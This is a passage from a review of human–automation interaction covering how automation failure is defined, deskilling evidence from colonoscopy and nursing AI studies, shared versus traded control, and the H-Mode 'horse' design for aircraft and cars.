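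Comparing this result with Jamieson and Skraaning's does not show that expertise protects people, because the experiments differ in the task, the measures and what failed, as well as in who took part.

### What counts as a failure of automation

Jamieson and Skraaning had earlier dismissed "slow motion, ping pong exchanges between journals", but they were now taking part in one. The exchange next turned to the objection about the valve, which depends on everyone knowing what it means for automation to fail.

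In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that nobody had properly defined "automation failure", so researchers were unsure which failures could test a prediction. A definition limited to breakdowns of the automatic system itself excludes many of the events that hurt people. They used aviation accidents as examples, including Asiana flight 214, where the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed but had not broken, so by the narrow definition the automation worked.

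One classification groups automation failures by mechanism. Some are elementary, such as a loss of power or a faulty program. In others, the automation works as its designers intended, but it acts in conditions nobody designed it for or hides a fault by continually compensating for a broken part. Still others come from how the automation interacts with people, for example through modes they can't see. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a complementary classification and takes a similarly broad view of failure. Operators care about what the automation does for them, so they see any loss of that help as a failure.

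A broader definition is better for investigating accidents because it includes cases that began with an equipment failure. In one near-disaster that Kaber and Endsley describe, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

But the broader definition of failure doesn't by itself make the nuclear experiment a fair test of the prediction, which requires a loss of support that grows with the degree of automation. Whether there was such a loss depends on how the procedure system behaved once the valve had stuck. If a more automated version continued the procedure as though the valve had closed, the crew had to notice a problem that the automation was hiding, and the test was fair. If the system displayed the valve's true position at every degree of automation, it was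 supporting the crew throughout.

A definition of automation failure that includes any bad outcome involving a machine is too broad for testing the lumberjack effect, because almost any accident could then serve as evidence that automation is harmful. Accident records leave out the flights on which the same automation prevented an accident. They show that experienced crews can lose track of what their automation is doing, but not how much more often this happens at higher degrees of automation.

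### Signallers, endoscopists and nurses

It is well established that automation helps operators while it works, and that losing it hurts the performance of newly trained people. The effect of losing it is less certain for professionals, partly because few experiments have taken their automation away.

Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson compared three levels of automation in a railway signalling experiment published in 2015. At the highest level, a computer set the routes for trains from the timetable. At the middle level, trains followed paths defined in advance, and at the lowest, the signaller was responsible for every movement. Workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during a disrupted service, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. Balfe and colleagues thought the middle level might still be worth having, because it gave much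 of the benefit with simpler and cheaper technology. This differs from Endsley's argument for intermediate automation. As with the stuck valve, however, the problem was in the system the operators were controlling, and the automation remained available to help.

Evidence from Poland comes closer to testing how operators perform when they return to manual work, although it did not come from a planned experiment. Four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations carried out without AI at these centres before and after the system was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

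The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop. If the AI did cause the drop, the result counts against the idea that the danger starts when machines choose actions. This system only pointed things out, and the doctors still decided what each one was and whether to remove it, but they seem to have lost some of the habit of searching.

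In 2025, Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods tested how AI support affects nurses' ability to recognise patients heading for an emergency. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten historical patient cases using three versions of AI support, which combined predictions and explanations in different ways. Every version improved the participants' assessments when the AI was most accurate and worsened them when it was misleading. Designers often add explanations so that people can catch an AI's mistakes, but the explanations in this study did not remove the harm.

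This agrees with Manzey and colleagues' result for wrong diagnoses. A nurse who believes a false prediction is already mistaken before anyone recommends a treatment, so letting her choose the treatment comes too late to help.

None of this makes such aids a bad bargain. Whether one is worth having depends on how often it is wrong, and Manzey and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation. By hand, their students misdiagnosed about 9 per cent of faults. With an aid they made almost no mistakes while it was right, and 18 of 42, or 43 per cent, followed it when it was wrong. If *q* is the share of faults that the aid gets wrong, and everyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis then finds the right one, the aid causes as many errors as it prevents when

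$$0.43\,q = 0.09, \quad \text{so } q \approx 0.21$$

An aid that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time would reduce misdiagnoses overall. The aid tested was wrong once in 19 faults, which works out at roughly 2 misdiagnoses per hundred faults with the aid, compared with 9 by hand. People would probably be warier of a worse aid, which would raise that one-fifth limit. The limit would be much lower if the aid's mistakes fell mostly in the cases where errors are most dangerous, or if operators lost skills that they later needed.

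A hospital can't calculate this from the AI's accuracy alone, because the 43 per cent figure describes people. Morey, Rayo and Woods say that before any such system goes into use, it should at least be tested with people using it, on cases where the AI performs well, moderately well and badly.

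## Sharing control and trading it

In many of these experiments, the person took over only once the machine had failed, but the two can also work together throughout. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, which introduced the ten levels, distinguished sharing control from trading it. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. A driving instructor shares control by reaching over to steer along with the learner, and trades it by swapping seats.

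Whether control is shared or traded depends on how the task is defined. With adaptive cruise control, the driver steers while the computer holds the gap to the car ahead. If the task is driving, they are sharing it, which fits well with Sheridan's 1989 definition, in which the person supervises some variables and controls others directly. If the task is holding the gap, the computer does it until it reaches its limits and hands it back, which is trading. Abbink and colleagues classify cruise control as trading. To avoid the ambiguity, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, apply the terms to each control separately. If the car also helped to turn the steering wheel, the driver would be sharing control of the steering and trading control of the speed.

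### The definition of 2018

The term "shared control" appeared in 348 publications in one large engineering database between 1966 and 1999, and in 2,078 between 2000 and 2016. Many of these publications left the term undefined or defined it differently, so Abbink and colleagues proposed a common definition, given here clause by clause.

| In shared control, ... | Meaning | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
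| "human(s) and robot(s)" | At least one of each, where a robot is any machine with some intelligence and autonomy that acts physically | Manual control and full automation |
| "are interacting congruently" | They act at the same time | Traded control |
| "in a perception-action cycle" | Both sense the situation and both act on it | Warnings and decision aids |
| "to perform a dynamic task" | The situation keeps changing as they work | A single judgment on fixed data |
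| "that either the human or the robot could execute individually under ideal circumstances" | Neither needs the other in principle | Stability systems that work faster than people can |

"Congruently" refers to timing, not agreement. A driver and a car that push the steering wheel in opposite directions are still sharing control. In *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems*, Gibo (2016) presented an earlier wording for the same group of researchers. It stated explicitly that the parties might have different goals, and it required only that the person could do the task.

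### Cases near the boundary

Drivers using adaptive cruise control may have to trade control with the car often. In a trial on expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, drivers had to switch the system off and on again each time traffic slowed below 40 miles per hour, and had to brake themselves whenever the car needed to slow faster than 2.5 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 metres per second takes 180 metres to stop, so a driver who found a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead would have to take over even if the system had detected it. Drivers in the trial preferred an accelerator pedal that pushed back against the foot as the gap to the car ahead closed, mainly because the constant switching annoyed them.

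A lane-departure warning system senses the lane marking, but the driver does all the steering, so control is neither shared nor traded. If the system turned the wheel a little instead of beeping, it would be sharing control.

Stability control is harder to classify. Some military aircraft are so unstable that no pilot can fly them if the computer fails. The pilot and computer are both active, but according to de Winter and colleagues they are doing different tasks, because the pilot could never do the computer's.

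The last clause of the definition is hard to apply to exoskeletons, the powered frames that people wear to support or strengthen their limbs. Abbink and colleagues want to include them. If "either the human or the robot" means that one of the two must be able to do the task alone, exoskeletons qualify, but so does stability control, because the computer can manage that alone. If it means that both must be able to, stability control is excluded, but so is an exoskeleton for someone with paralysed legs. The best fix is to let "ideal circumstances" include a healthy body, because people with healthy legs can walk, whereas nobody can stabilise the aircraft. Even then, an exoskeleton for lifting loads too heavy for any human would not count.

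The same clause has led to an argument about automatic emergency braking, which acts when a collision is perhaps 0.8 seconds away. Part of the paper by De Winter and colleagues is a debate in which De Winter argues for trading control and Abbink for sharing it. Their joint introduction lists emergency braking as traded control. Abbink then excludes it from the comparison because it acts only where people are too slow, and De Winter accuses him of removing a counterexample by redefining the subject. De Winter is right about the definition, since Sheridan and Verplank put no such condition on trading. But Abbink has a better reason to treat emergency braking separately, because no driver relies on it in ordinary traffic and it therefore does little to make anyone inattentive.

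A brain-controlled wheelchair can share control with its user or trade it. Electrodes on the user's scalp pick up brain activity, for example when the user imagines moving a hand, and software translates it into a command. The signals are slow and often ambiguous, so the wheelchair also uses its own sensors. Control is traded through "gating", in which a signal from one party lets the other take over. When control is shared, the software combines the user's signal and the sensor data into each command, which is called "fusion". The wheelchair might infer that the user wants to go left and choose the next doorway as the place to turn. It then has to announce the turn early enough for the user to overrule it. Some systems can also detect the brain's response to a mistake and use it as a correction.

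### Two robots that cut bone

Surgeons who replace a joint have to cut the bone to fit the implant. With the ROBODOC system, the surgeon chooses the implant and its position on a scan before the operation. The robot then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches and can stop it. The RIO system from MAKO Surgical also follows a plan made in advance, but the surgeon moves the robotic arm by hand and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned region. Engineers call this kind of software boundary a virtual fixture.

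Abbink and colleagues present ROBODOC as automation under supervision and the MAKO arm as shared control. Both could cut equally accurately, but the surgeon's role differs when something is wrong. If the robot's estimate of the bone's position is wrong, ROBODOC will continue until the surgeon notices and stops it. The MAKO arm cuts only where the surgeon pushes, so a surgeon who has doubts can stop pushing. But the arm's boundary would also be in the wrong place, so it might resist a correct cut and permit a bad one.

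The MAKO arm also only loosely fits the idea that both parties are active at once. Well inside the boundary, the surgeon does the cutting and feels nothing from the machine. The machine monitors the tool throughout, but the two share control only at the edge.

Both systems benefit from the rigidity of bone, which lets a robot match its plan to the patient accurately. Soft tissue moves and deforms, so it is harder to let a robot work on it alone. Abbink and colleagues report no patient outcomes for either system, though they argue that outcomes should count for more than precision.

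### Four task levels

A driver and a car can share control of more than steering. Abbink and colleagues divide a task into four levels, each of which supplies the goal for the one below.

| Level | Example in driving | How person and machine might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Planning a route to the destination | A joystick moves easily towards routes that suit the driver and stiffly towards others |
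| Tactical | Deciding to merge into the next lane | The indicator lever is stiff when changing lanes is a bad idea |
| Operational | Matching the speed of that lane and keeping a gap | Both act on the pedal or the steering wheel |
| Execution | Moving the controls with muscles or motors | A powered brace and the driver's own muscles move one arm |

Abbink and colleagues suggested the joystick and the indicator lever for future designs, and the brace is this report's own example. Most existing work on sharing control through force concerns the operational level.

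These task levels differ from levels of automation, because a machine could do none, some or all of the work at each one. They also differ from the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Deciding on a lane change and holding a gap both involve sensing, analysis, choice and action, but a lane change takes place over a longer time.

The levels complicate the meaning of trading. A driver who sets the gap on her cruise control makes a tactical choice and hands the operational work to the computer. Abbink and colleagues call this trading between levels, although the two are not exactly taking turns, because she still controls the choice of gap while the computer maintains it. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a similar division, in which an operator makes the high-level decisions for a group of robots while software keeps them in formation and away from obstacles,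 but calls it shared control. Anyone comparing studies of "shared control" therefore has to check what the human and the machine each did at each level.

### The three axioms

Abbink and colleagues also state three axioms. They are closer to recommendations than to axioms in the mathematical sense:

1. Sharing should combine the efforts of both parties so that each directly perceives how the other is influencing the result, without having to wait for the vehicle or tool to respond.
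2. Sharing does most for safety where conditions can quickly go beyond what the machine's designers planned for, and the person has to adapt fast. It does most for performance where the person's abilities are the main limit and the machine complements them.
3. Researchers should test a system inside and outside the conditions its designers intended, across the whole range in which people might realistically use it.

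When the steering wheel moves under her hands, the driver can tell what the car is about to do before it moves sideways, and she can resist at once if she disagrees. Abbink and colleagues add that designers should model the machine's behaviour on human behaviour to keep such conflicts rare, and that the person must have the time and ability to influence the machine when conflicts occur.

They don't apply the first axiom consistently. They reject gating as shared control partly because it violates the axiom, but they accept an experimental heart surgery system in which the robot moves its instruments with the heartbeat while the surgeon works on an image that appears still. That system is useful because the surgeon doesn't feel what the robot is adding. It seems best to treat the axiom as advice for cases where the person may need to disagree with the machine.

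The second axiom is really a hypothesis. Abbink and colleagues believed that sharing could avoid many of the known problems of trading, but admitted that solid evidence was lacking. Researchers, including Abbink's group, had usually compared sharing with manual control under the conditions the shared system was designed for, an approach the group called "rather self-confirming". The group knew of no tests of a brain-controlled system at or beyond the limits of its intended task.

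That is why the third axiom matters most. Gibo gave the example of a steering aid that guides the driver along the centre of the lane, on the assumption that the system knows where the centre is. In tests where it did, drivers performed better with less effort. Such tests can't show what happens when the system has the wrong lane. In the same tutorial, Erwin Boer gave an invented example in which automation cuts rear-end collisions from 110 to 60 and cars leaving the road from 35 to 25, but raises crashes at complex junctions from 110 to 120. An experimenter who tested only on motorways would see the improvements and miss the increase at junctions.

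### When taking turns is better

The great advantage of trading control is that the person can do something else while the machine has it. Abbink and colleagues accept that trading may be the better choice if the machine can identify every situation that needs a person and announce it early enough for that person to get back into the loop. De Winter and colleagues add that the environment should be fairly simple and that the vehicle should be able to bring itself to safety if nobody responds. In their debate, Abbink bases the choice on whether the manufacturer takes responsibility while the automation is driving. If the driver is still responsible, he wants control to be shared.

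Mercedes-Benz met these conditions by restricting where its system could operate. The 2021 version that De Winter and colleagues describe worked on certain motorway sections at up to 60 kilometres per hour and gave the driver ten seconds' notice. At that speed, a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. At 30 metres per second it would cover 300 metres, so the system would have to detect trouble three times as far away as the lorry that suddenly appeared in front of our driver.

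De Winter objects that sharing control defeats much of the purpose of automation. A person who stays in the loop can still make mistakes, and the person and the automation can steer against each other. Petermeijer, who moderates the debate, concludes that trading is best in simple environments and sharing in moderately complex ones, while in the most complex, such as busy city centres, the driver may have to work without automation. This is plausible, but the curves in the graph illustrating it are hypothetical, and the boundaries will move as automation improves. De Winter and colleagues could cite only a few experiments that directly compared sharing with trading.

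*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) is a newer comparison of trading and sharing control. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and guided a simulated robot along a forest path with pools of toxic waste, which the robot's navigation software could not detect. In the trading condition, the robot drove itself until the participant pressed a button and steered with a joystick. In the sharing condition, the robot always did the steering, but the participant could shift its intended path by up to five metres to either side. The software shifted the path by penalising other routes in its planner. It never reduced the penalty for a route through a known obstacle, so participants could not steer the robot into one.

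Two experiments, each with 20 participants, found that sharing was about as efficient as trading but did not significantly reduce workload. In the second experiment, participants also had to spot animals, which should have made any spare attention useful. Groups of 20 are small enough that the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit. We can also infer little about emergencies, since the automation did not fail and the participants knew that avoiding the pools was their job. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that sharing must be less work. In the group's previous version, the robot returned to its own path as soon as people stopped correcting it, and they complained of "fighting against the robot".

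### Cooperative guidance and control

Frank Flemisch, who led the work on the horse metaphor, developed a broader concept called cooperative guidance and control, which covers sharing control, trading it and mixing the two. "Guidance" means choosing manoeuvres and "control" means carrying them out from moment to moment, roughly the tactical and operational levels. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes two designs based on this concept. In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver delegates whole manoeuvres to the car through a special interface, so the two cooperate mainly on guidance. In H-Mode, they also cooperate on control, through forces on the controls.

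Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, try to reconcile the two groups' vocabularies. They imagine two people carrying a table while a third says "turn around" or goes ahead to open the door. The carriers share control of the table, while the third person cooperates with them without sharing control. If a robot that senses obstacles and steers around them replaced one carrier, it would also share control with the remaining person. A simple wagon would not share control, because it would only help with the weight.

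Flemisch and colleagues describe cooperation by its typical attributes rather than by a strict definition. These include compatible goals, the ability of each side to predict the other, and a way to settle conflicts. A person and a machine can therefore share control without cooperating much. For example, a car shares control with its driver but cooperates poorly if it keeps pulling towards the centre of the lane while she tries to give a cyclist more room. Flemisch and colleagues also add a layer for communication about the cooperation, in which the person and machine might settle who will do what before either has to act.

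The joint paper did not remove all the differences in terminology:

| Arrangement | Abbink and colleagues, 2018 | Flemisch and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and car both turn the wheel | Shared control | Shared control |
| Wheelchair and user jointly decide on a turn | Shared control at the tactical level | Shared guidance, an extension of shared control |
| A device advises but does not act | Not shared control | Can be cooperation without shared control |
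| The car drives and the person monitors | Traded control | Supervisory control, a special form of traded control |
| The driver steers and the car holds the gap | Traded control of the speed | Driving as a whole is shared by dividing it into parts |

The difference in the wheelchair row is mostly one of terminology, because Flemisch's group reserves "control" for fast, physical action and Abbink's group uses it at every level. The difference in the last row matters more, because if dividing a task into parts counts as sharing, a driver who hasn't touched the pedals for an hour is sharing control of the car. A study could then report this as evidence about shared control even though she had no part in controlling the car's speed.

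## The horse as a model for automated vehicles

H-Mode, in which a driver and a car cooperate through forces on the controls, grew out of work on airliners. Frank Flemisch, then a visiting researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, and five colleagues there thought automation had cut pilots off from their aircraft. In a 2003 report, they proposed the horse as a model because a rider can let a horse find its own way and still feel what it is doing.

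### What pilots could no longer feel

In an ordinary car, the controls also give the driver information. The steering wheel goes light when the front tyres lose their grip. According to Flemisch and colleagues, the sticks in some airliners, including those made by Airbus, were simple spring-loaded devices. Pilots could feel their own inputs, but not what the other pilot was doing or whether the aircraft was able to follow the command. The automation flew most of the time anyway. Manufacturers had added each new function as another box, often without an overall plan for the cockpit, and one box could unexpectedly override another.

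In *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, Schutte, Goodrich and Williams later described the result as three languages. To turn left, a pilot can move the stick, dial a new heading on the autopilot panel, or type the name of a waypoint into the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along a stored route. All three systems can control parts of the flight at the same time. A typed name also doesn't show which way the aircraft will turn. In *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues give the example of American Airlines flight 965, which crashed near Cali in Colombia after the crew mistakenly entered a waypoint unrelated to their route.

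### How a metaphor guides a design

Designers rarely meet the people who use their machines. Users have to infer how a machine works from its controls, labels and behaviour, and may end up understanding it differently from the designer. A familiar comparison gives designers and users the same starting point. The best-known example is the computer desktop, which Xerox introduced and Apple and others refined. Someone who has put papers into folders can guess what happens when she drags a document onto a picture of a folder. The comparison doesn't have to be exact, since people soon get used to differences such as a computer folder that can hold a hundred other folders.

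Flemisch and colleagues introduced the horse with a story about a cyclist who is late for an appointment in a crowded, unfamiliar park. She can't steer and read a map at the same time, so she keeps having to stop. Then she sees a policeman whose horse lets him move quickly through the same crowd while he pays attention to the people around him. Flemisch and colleagues wanted vehicles to have several of the horse's traits.

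| What the horse does | What the vehicle would do |
|---|---|
| Avoids trees and people unprompted | Detect obstacles and avoid them by itself |
| Signals through its body what it is about to do | Move the stick or wheel so that the driver feels each manoeuvre |
| Slows down when unsure where to go, and tries to involve the rider | Become more cautious and lead the driver back into the task |
| Notices how attentive the rider is | Measure the driver's involvement, and bring itself to a safe state if the driver is incapacitated |

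Reins carry signals in both directions between horse and driver. In an example from Goodrich and colleagues, a horse pulling a cart turns its head to go around a rut. The driver feels the tension change and can relax the reins to accept the detour or tighten them to refuse. If the reins are slack, the horse can tell that nobody is paying much attention. A warning beep could draw attention to the rut, but it couldn't indicate a direction or let the driver respond.

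Others had already used the horse as a model, including the builders of a mobile robot in 1990. Flemisch and colleagues went into much more detail about how rider and horse communicate, with appendices on leg pressure, weight shifts and ear position. They said they did not want a replica of a horse, a temperamental vehicle, or one that routinely operates without a person.

### Tight rein and loose rein

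In dressage, the rider controls the horse very directly, which Flemisch and colleagues call tight rein. A cowboy roping cattle uses a loose rein and lets the horse do more by itself while he handles the rope. He is still in the saddle, so he can feel what the horse is doing and correct it or take over. In a vehicle, tight rein is manual control with some help, and loose rein is a high degree of automation with the driver's hand still on the control.

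The names "tight rein" and "loose rein" describe the person's hold. The machine's level of haptic authority, meaning how stiffly it holds the control around its target position, is low in tight rein and high in loose rein.

Suppose our driver is in loose rein when a ball rolls out from between two parked cars. She grips the wheel firmly, and the lead passes to her. She doesn't have to find a switch, and people tend to use more force anyway when they want more influence.

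The 2003 report left open how the transition between tight and loose rein should work. The two could be separate modes or the ends of a continuum. There could be a middle position in which person and machine contribute equally, or control could always rest mainly with one or the other. A continuum would let the driver take exactly as much control as she wants, but at many points along it, it would be hard to tell who was steering.

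Giving the driver's and the automation's steering equal weight can also be dangerous. In *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) consider a fork in the road where the driver wants to go left and the automation is set to go right. Averaging the two would take the car straight into whatever stands between the roads. They propose "arbitration", a fast negotiation that ends in one joint action. The forces on the wheel may settle it. If not, a separate program can moderate and decide when time is running out. Flemisch later analysed who should prevail, using the concepts of authority and responsibility.

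### NASA's aircraft

In the first prototype, a researcher behind a curtain played the part of the automation, using a stick electronically linked to the participant's. The participants knew this, and the curtain was open during training. They controlled a simulated vehicle that could only move along a line. They started and stopped it, kept a distance from another vehicle, and switched between tight and loose rein. Sometimes the participant and the researcher had different information about which distances were dangerous, and they had to find a compromise by pushing on their sticks.

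The team developed a small vocabulary of signals from these sessions. A vibration indicated danger and the degree of automation, a push moved the stick away from danger, and a double tick requested a change of speed or distance. Goodrich and colleagues report that most of these signals matched what people expected, but they don't say how many people took part. The study explains where the design came from but is weak evidence that it works.

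In the aircraft version, tight rein means that the pilot steers and the automation pushes on the stick only when it detects an imminent conflict, such as another aircraft ahead. If the pilot clearly means to continue, the automation can reduce or stop its resistance. In loose rein, the automation carries out a defined task, such as following an airway. The pilot can rest a hand on the stick to feel the automation's commands, or press lightly to change a detail, such as where on the runway to land.

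Unlike an ordinary flight management computer, the system will not fly a whole route by itself. A horse knows what its rider wants now but not what the rider has planned for later, and the designers deliberately kept this limitation so that the pilot would have something to do at regular intervals. On an approach to land, for example, the pilot has to confirm at a set height that it is safe to continue, or the aircraft abandons the landing. Such a check could also reveal that a pilot is unconscious. Goodrich and colleagues mention the Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart, where the crew's incapacitation went undetected until it was too late.

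NASA then tested the system in a simulator with a moving cockpit, with and without turbulence. *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System* concluded that it remained useful in both conditions. Goodrich, Schutte and Williams report in *Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update* that only five pilots took part, and that all five rated the system easy or very easy to learn.

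A larger study compared a simplified version against both manual control and full automation. Twenty-four pilots flew routes over a fictitious island in a desktop simulator while doing sums and watching for dots on a screen. In the simplified version, the automation held the aircraft on each straight segment and released it at the end. The pilot then steered onto the next segment and pulled a trigger to re-engage the automation.

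In one run for each pilot, the automation switched itself off without an alert. Pilots using the stick-based system noticed after 26.4 seconds on average, and those using full automation after 117.0 seconds. This difference is less convincing than it looks, mainly because the failure happened at a turn. In full automation, the aircraft kept turning and the pilot had to notice this on the displays, whereas pilots using the stick-based system were already steering and found that the automation would not re-engage. A failure halfway along a straight segment, while the pilot was busy doing sums, would have been a harder test.

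The groups were also small, as the reported statistics are consistent with eight pilots in each. Times in full automation had a standard deviation of 117 seconds, compared with 7 for the other group. Schutte and colleagues used a test that assumes the two groups vary about equally. A version without that assumption gives a probability of about 0.06 that chance alone would produce such a gap, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

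Their other results mostly favoured the stick-based system, but few were statistically significant. Pilots using it answered 149 of 224 SAGAT questions about the flight correctly, compared with 138 in full automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated its mental demand at 12.5 on a 20-point scale, clearly below the 16.6 for manual flight. For flying without the extra tasks, 15 of the 24 pilots preferred the stick-based system, six preferred full automation and three preferred manual control.

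It isn't clear how far this applies to airline crews. The paper's abstract describes the participants as qualified to fly on instruments, while its method section says they were not and that they had between 50 and 300 hours of flying time. Either way, they were not the professionals whose confusion had prompted the 2003 report. Schutte and colleagues also say their design has a weakness because the pilot has to remember to make the next move. A vibration and a sound announced every turn in the experiment, and the researchers planned to test later what happens when those warnings fail.

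### Cars with active sticks

Meanwhile, the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Munich were applying the idea to cars. In *Towards an H-Mode for highly automated vehicles*, Kienle, Damböck and colleagues (2009) were also concerned about drivers falling out of the loop.

In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008), ten people drove a simulated car along a winding 3.5-kilometre road, using a stick that could push back. They drove by hand, in tight rein, in loose rein and in full automation. In loose rein, strong forces on the stick did most of the driving, but the driver still had to push a little in curves and to accelerate. In full automation, drivers could let go of the stick. If the car left its lane in either rein mode, a "virtual gravel pit" produced a tick, then a vibration and finally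 a force back towards the lane.

Drivers also did a visual search task, completing an average of 6.6 items when driving by hand and 35.2 in full automation. At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning sounded. All five drivers in full automation left the road, while all five in loose rein stayed on it, although some briefly entered the opposite lane.

Flemisch and colleagues call these data preliminary and give no statistical test, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the mode made no difference, the probability that the five drivers who left the road would be exactly the five in full automation is 1 in 252. The experiment can't show why loose rein helped. Drivers in that mode had a hand on the stick, were already pushing it in the curve, and could feel the automation's forces. A system that only required drivers to keep a hand on the stick might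 have done as well.

A later prototype measured how firmly the driver held the stick. In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues added a third mode, secured rein, whose name refers to a rider laying the reins down.

| Mode | Driver's hand | What the driver does | What the automation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight rein | Firm grip | Steers and accelerates | Adds small forces towards a suitable path |
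| Loose rein | Light grip | Chooses manoeuvres and adjusts speed or position in the lane | Steers and controls the speed |
| Secured rein | Off the stick | Can attend to something else | Drives and chooses manoeuvres, on specially approved roads |

The car enters tight rein at one level of grip and leaves it at another, so it doesn't switch back and forth when the driver's grip is near the limit. While the car is changing modes, the stick vibrates faster and faster. If the driver presses the button for tight rein with her hands off the stick, the car warns her and stays in its current mode, because otherwise nobody would be steering.

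Twenty people aged 19 to 34 tried this in a simulator with ten minutes of training. They were most comfortable with the division of control in loose rein, rating it 6.1 out of 7. They said it felt safer than tight rein, and they enjoyed having more to do than in secured rein. When asked whether they had generally known which mode they were in, they gave an average of 5.35 out of 7. Baltzer and colleagues count this as a success, but the standard deviation was 1.93, so some participants must have answered below the midpoint. Those people would be at risk on a real road, because a driver who mistakes tight rein for loose rein thinks the car is steering when it mostly isn't. The study tested usability and did not include an automation failure.

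### Ordering manoeuvres

In Conduct-by-Wire, a project at TU Darmstadt, the driver delegates whole manoeuvres, such as lane changes. H-Mode also lets her choose manoeuvres in loose rein, but she can feel and influence the steering throughout. If she wants to give a cyclist another half metre, she presses the stick slightly to one side. A command to follow the lane doesn't cover this, so the designer would have to provide a separate one. But a command is explicit, while a small push could mean that she wants either more room or a different lane.

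*Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* reports good performance and acceptance for both designs, but only from pilot studies, and these can't establish which design is better.

Flemisch's group has since combined the two ideas in *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022). Riders start a long sequence of behaviour, such as a canter, with a brief signal, and the group wanted drivers to do the same on a steering wheel. The driver twists or pushes the wheel, or swipes a hand along the rim. The car then changes lane or turns if it calculates that this is safe.

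They tested both kinds of gesture with 26 people in a simulator without motion, under two conditions based on the automation scale published by the engineering society SAE. The first was level 2, at which the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible and in this study had to keep a hand on the wheel. The second combined levels 3 and 4, at which the car drives itself for a time without supervision.

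In every condition, more than three-quarters of the traffic situations ended as they should have. That rate is encouraging for a prototype but far too low for a road. Most of the trouble came at level 2, where drivers used the wheel both to steer and to give the car commands. Some twisted it too gently for the software to recognise a gesture, and slowly changed lanes by hand without the car ever starting its manoeuvre. When drivers swiped, the software could detect an unintended two-handed gesture because their other hand had to stay on the wheel. Participants preferred twisting and pushing to swiping, and at levels 3 and 4 they also preferred twisting and pushing to driving by hand. They liked level 2 less than either manual or highly automated driving.

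This is awkward for the horse metaphor, because at level 2 the driver and the machine steer together, which is what the metaphor is used to argue for. Herzberger and colleagues think the design needs refining and want it tested in real traffic, where drivers would also feel the road through the steering.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Flemisch and colleagues warned from the start that riding takes substantial training and that horses need watching even on routine rides. Horses also behave in ways that would be undesirable in a car. Trainers have to accustom a young horse to strange objects, such as a sack, until it stops shying at them. A rider who gives inconsistent signals can make a horse so tense that it ignores them, and a horse may not follow a hesitant rider when there is danger.

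Training is less of a problem than it seems. Riders spend years refining their signals for competition, but Flemisch and colleagues point out that many people who drive carts for work learn what they need through informal instruction and trial and error. H-Mode also replaces most of a rider's signals with a few pushes, ticks and changes of grip, which participants in the simulators learned quickly. But none of these evaluations followed people for months, so they can't show whether drivers would still use the signals correctly in an emergency after a long time in loose rein.

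A more serious difference is that a horse has a stake in its own safety. It may break a leg if it steps into a hole, and evolution has made it cautious in places no trainer prepared it for. A car has no such interest, so its caution depends on what its developers have programmed or trained it to recognise. In 2006 Goodrich and colleagues doubted that automation could reliably tell an empty bag on the road from a lump of concrete. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, but a car that mistakes one for the other still suffers nothing from the error. The horse's self-interest can also endanger its rider, as when a frightened horse bolts, whereas developers can at least design a car to protect the people in and around it.

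Disobedience is useful only if the machine is usually right when it resists. Suppose that in one in 10,000 manoeuvres the driver is heading for a hazard she hasn't noticed, and that the car detects 99 per cent of these hazards. Suppose it also detects a nonexistent hazard in one in 1,000 safe manoeuvres. Over a million manoeuvres, it would resist 99 times with good reason and about 1,000 times without, so only 9 per cent of its resistance would be justified. Drivers would soon learn to push through it. If false alarms fell to one in 100,000 safe manoeuvres, 91 per cent of its resistance would be justified. Limiting how hard the car can resist, as NASA did for its aircraft, is sensible when false alarms are common, but it also lets a mistaken driver push on into real danger.

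The comparison with the desktop also has a weakness, because office workers already knew desks and folders, while most drivers have never held a rein. Flemisch and colleagues chose the horse because people in almost any culture understand it, but someone can know that horses avoid trees without knowing what a slight pull on the reins means. In 2008 Flemisch and colleagues called the metaphor a "seed crystal" for an understanding that designers and users could share, though it may help designers more than users. None of the evaluations compared drivers who had heard about the horse metaphor with drivers who hadn't.

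The difficulties at level 2 point to another difference between riding a horse and sharing control of a car. A rider's pull on the reins is only a signal, because the horse does all the walking. When a driver and a motor can both turn a steering wheel that is connected to the road wheels, each push is both a signal and a steering movement.

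## How forces on a control divide authority

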